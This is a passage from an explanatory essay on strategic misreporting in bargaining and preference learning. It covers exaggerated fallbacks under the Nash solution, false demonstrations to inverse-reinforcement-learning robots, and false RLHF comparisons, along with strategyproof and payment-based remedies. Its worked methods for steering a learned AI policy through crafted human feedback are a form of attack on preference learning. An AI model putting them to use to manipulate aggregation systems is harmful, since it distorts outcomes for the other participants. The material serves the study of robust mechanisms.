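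The parties can reach the market outcome if both declare that equal shares of the orchard and the vineyard are equally valuable, and that their utility is the sum of the two. The Nash solution always gives B at least half of what B claims everything is worth. So whatever A declares, A's fractions of the orchard and the vineyard can add up to at most 1, and 75 and 25 per cent is the best such combination for A. The same reasoning applies to B. Many divisions fit the two declarations equally well, so Sobel's game also lets the parties propose how to break ties.

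*Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (Kıbrıs, 2002) extends the analysis to parties that own goods before they bargain and keep them if they reach no agreement. When two such parties declare linear utilities in equilibrium, the outcome is one that a market could have produced from what they originally owned. With more than two parties, the result also requires that everyone prefer having some of every good to lacking any one of them. It holds for every efficient bargaining solution that leaves nobody below the declared fallback. If everyone lies in this way, who owned what at the start matters more than which solution the arbitrator chose. This prediction is uncertain because Sobel also found equilibria in which the parties declare non-linear utilities.

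### Exaggerating the fallback

Restricting utilities to 0 and 1 rules out lies about scale and curvature, but people can still benefit from lying. *Random Assignment Under Bi-Valued Utilities* (Aziz and Brown, 2020) gives an example in which a lottery assigns five people one item each. Two people like only the first item, two like only the second, and the fifth likes the other three. If they disagree, the items are assigned purely at random, so someone who likes one item has a disagreement utility of 1/5.

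Under the Nash solution, each of the two people who like the first item gets it with probability 1/2. If one of them falsely claims to like the second item as well, her supposed disagreement utility rises to 2/5. The disagreement utilities of the four people competing for the two items then add up to 1, which leaves a surplus of 1, and the Nash solution gives each person a quarter of it. The liar's reported utility is therefore 2/5 + 1/4 = 13/20. This consists of an 11/20 chance of the item she wants and a 2/20 chance of the one she doesn't, so lying raises her true utility from 1/2 to 11/20.

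Aziz and Brown contrast this with the Hylland-Zeckhauser rule, which gives everyone an equal budget of artificial money to spend on chances of getting the items. When each person's utilities take only two values, no individual or group can benefit from lying under that rule.

People can also lie directly about their fallbacks. Suppose two parties with linear utilities divide one unit, and both true fallbacks are worth zero. Exaggerating a fallback raises the liar's share by half the exaggeration, so if B is honest, A can get almost everything by claiming that its fallback is worth almost the whole unit. If both exaggerate, any pair of claims that adds up to exactly 1 is an equilibrium, and each party gets what it claimed. If the claims add up to more than 1, the arbitrator finds no acceptable deal, even though every split would have been better than no deal.

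A party can mislead an analyst who studies past negotiations by refusing deals it would like to accept. Suppose A's fallback is worth zero, but A turns down an offer of 0.1. An analyst who assumes the refusal is sincere will raise the estimate of A's fallback to at least 0.1. A will then get at least 0.05 more in each later negotiation, so two negotiations are enough to recover the 0.1 it gave up.

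Removing the incentive to lie may not be enough to make people bargain honestly. *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining* found that people in sealed-bid experiments persistently shaded their bids even when honesty was strictly the best strategy.

### False demonstrations

In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) consider a robot that learns from several people's demonstrations and then acts on behalf of them all. They apply a theorem about collective decisions that Allan Gibbard proved in 1978. If the demonstrations matter to people only through their effect on the robot, and each person has a dominant strategy (a demonstration that is best for them whatever the others do), then the robot's rule must be a random mixture of rules that allow only two outcomes and rules that let one person choose alone. This holds however the robot combines the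 inferred rewards, including by the Nash solution. Restricting the preferences people might have can avoid this result, which is why a dominant strategy exists when everyone is known to want more of a single good.

One might hope that a useful lie would be too hard to find. Fickinger and colleagues show that this is not so for maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which applies the Boltzmann model to whole trajectories. Their robot pools everyone's demonstrations and looks for rewards that would make it visit each kind of place as often, on average, as the demonstrators did. If φ counts the visits in a demonstration, and person i wants the robot's counts to be $f_i$, she should come as close as possible to

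$$\phi(\tau_i)=N f_i-\sum_{j\ne i}\phi(\tau_j)$$

where N is the number of people. Suppose two people each demonstrate a walk of 40 steps. One wants the robot to spend 24 steps on grass, and the other's walk spends 16 there. The first should spend 32 steps on grass, so that the average is 24. A computer can find the best false demonstration in polynomial time.

An earlier paper with the same title, by Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), tested such lies in a 5-by-6 grid with three types of reward, which the demonstrator valued at 0.9, 1 and 0. The demonstrator did best by being honest when the other person cared only about the first type, but a false demonstration was better when the other person cared only about the third, which was worthless to the demonstrator. An analyst therefore has most reason to suspect demonstrations when the parties' interests conflict, as they do in most bargaining.

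The averaging trick works because the robot fits one reward function to everybody. Bargaining requires estimating each party's rewards separately, which would prevent the trick, but a party could still demonstrate preferences it doesn't have.

### False answers to comparisons

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies people who compare AI responses and want to steer the resulting policy. It examines the version of Zhong and colleagues' pessimistic method that maximises the average of the parties' utilities. In one example, two people must share a policy that gives either response a or response b.

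| | Utility of a | Utility of b |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1, true | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Person 1, claimed | 0 | 0.75 |
| Person 2, true | 0.5 | 0 |

If both people answer honestly, a has the higher total utility. If person 1 answers as though a were worthless, b has the higher total, and person 1's true utility rises from 0.5 to 0.75. The same lie helps person 1 under the Nash solution. Suppose lotteries are allowed and no deal is worth zero to both people. The solution is a for certain if both are honest, but an even chance of a and b if person 1 lies, which is worth 0.625 to person 1. Claiming that a is worse than no deal would raise the chance of b further.

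In another example, a single liar among k people destroys almost all the welfare. One of two responses is very good for everyone else but worthless to the liar, who slightly prefers the other. The liar pretends to care enormously about a feature of the other response that nobody actually cares about, so the method chooses that response. This lie would not change the Nash solution, because it only inflates the scale of the liar's gain.

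Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that if a method always makes honesty each person's best strategy, it can guarantee no more than 1/k of the highest possible total utility, where k is the number of people. For example, suppose ten people each have a different favourite worth 1 to them and almost nothing to anyone else, and they all share a second choice worth 0.99 to each of them. The second choice has a total utility of 9.9. But Gibbard's theorem implies that such a method must mostly pick somebody's favourite, for a total of about 1. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses random dictatorship, which follows the wishes of one person chosen at random, as its main example of a method that makes honesty the best strategy.

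The theorem is about the sum of utilities, but Nash welfare is also low in this example. The geometric mean of the ten people's expected utilities cannot exceed their average, which is about 0.1, whereas the shared second choice gives a geometric mean of 0.99. The bound is for the worst case, and the loss could be much smaller when people's favourites are similar.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also propose a method that leaves people little to gain by lying. For each feature of a response, it takes the median of the weights that people seem to give the feature, with a margin for uncertainty. If three people's weights are 1, 2 and 3, the person whose weight is 3 cannot move the median by claiming 100. Estimation errors still let people gain something by lying, but the possible gain shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where n is the number of comparisons per person.

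This method is unsuitable for most bargaining. It assumes that a policy can set the average level of each feature independently, but in bargaining a larger share for A means a smaller one for B. With only two parties, the usual median is the average, so it does not protect against exaggeration. The proof that the method approaches the highest total utility also relies on the median approaching the mean as the number of people grows, which does not happen when preferences are lopsided. If 70 per cent of people give a feature a weight of −1 and the rest give it 10, the median is −1 but the mean is 2.3.

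### Paying for honesty or tolerating lies

Payments can give people a reason to report their preferences honestly. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) uses the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, which charges each party for the harm its report does to the others. This requires that the parties can exchange money and value it on a common scale.

*Mechanism Design for Fair Division* (2012) describes a method for dividing goods without payments in which nobody benefits from lying and each party gets at least 1/e, or about 37 per cent, of its utility under the Nash solution. No such method can guarantee everyone more than half of that utility. Brânzei, Gkatzelis and Mehta (2016) point out a drawback of the 2012 method in *Nash Social Welfare Approximation for Strategic Agents*: it leaves some of the goods unallocated.

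A bargaining rule that tolerates lies may still do fairly well if utilities are linear. Brânzei and colleagues analyse the rule that maximises the product of declared utilities when the fallback is to get nothing. If true utilities are linear, the geometric mean of the parties' utilities in any equilibrium is at least half of its maximum. According to *The Incentive Ratio in Exchange Economies* (2016), a single party with linear utility can at most double its utility by lying under this rule. When goods are useful only in combination, like left and right shoes, the possible loss is much larger and grows in proportion to the number of parties.

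For such goods, Brânzei and colleagues recommend a trading post, in which each party divides a fixed budget among the goods and receives a share of each good equal to its share of the spending on that good. Nobody has to declare or infer a utility function, and the equilibria come arbitrarily close to the maximum Nash welfare.

### When lying costs too much

Acting out a lie can be expensive. A commuter who takes a slow route every day to mislead an observer arrives late every day. Fickinger and colleagues model this by assuming that person i chooses a demonstration to maximise

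$$\beta R_i(\tau_i)+\mathbb{E}\,R_i(\text{robot's behaviour})$$

where β measures how much her own demonstration matters to her compared with what the robot does. Suppose rewards are whole numbers and no trajectory is worth more than M in total. A false demonstration then costs at least β and can bring in at most M, so nobody lies if β is greater than M. (Fickinger and colleagues define M as the largest reward for a single step, but over several steps the argument needs the largest total.)

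Smaller losses from lying can also discourage it. Suppose three people vote on three options, with ties broken at random, and one of them values the options at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. If one of the others votes for her second choice and the other for her third, an honest vote produces a three-way tie worth 1/3 to her on average. Voting for her second choice gets her 0.4. But if she also directly receives the option she votes for, with β equal to 1, lying loses her 0.1 on that option and gains her only 0.067 from the group's choice, so she votes honestly. Fickinger and colleagues calculate that the proportion of possible utility functions for which lying can benefit the voter falls from 1/3 to 1/9.

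In the grid experiment, the liar became honest only when β was above about 100. In most important negotiations, the agreement matters much more than the choices used to infer people's utilities, so β is well below 1.

A long record of choices can deter lying even when each choice has low stakes. Suppose someone chooses repeatedly between an option worth 0.5 to her and one worth 0.45, and the robot then acts once. Over 100 rounds, if she chooses the worse option more than 10 per cent of the time, she loses more than 0.5, which is more than she could gain from the robot's action. If the options differed by only 0.01, the same deterrent would take 500 rounds. People therefore lose least by lying when options are close in value, and those choices are often the most informative about curvature.

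Direct questions about risk are harder to manipulate if the stakes are real. Suppose we ask A, whose true utility is √s, to choose between half a unit for certain and an even chance of a whole unit. The certain half is worth 0.707 to A and the gamble 0.5. To appear risk neutral, A would have to choose the gamble about half the time, losing an average of about 0.10 in utility per question. Lying raises A's utility from the negotiation by 0.13, so A gains from it if we ask one such question but not if we ask two. If the questions are hypothetical, A loses nothing by lying.

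The safest evidence is behaviour from before anyone knew that it would affect a negotiation, since nobody can go back and change it. The proposer of the two-round negotiation suggested preferring old records, and this is a good reason to do so, but the protection doesn't last. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) observes that people who provide feedback become strategic once they understand how a system combines it. A union that learns how an arbitrator used its last ten years of choices can plan the next ten accordingly. It may also be able to decide which old records to hand over. Old records also rarely show what a party would do without a deal, so a union whose past choices were honest can still exaggerate its fallback.
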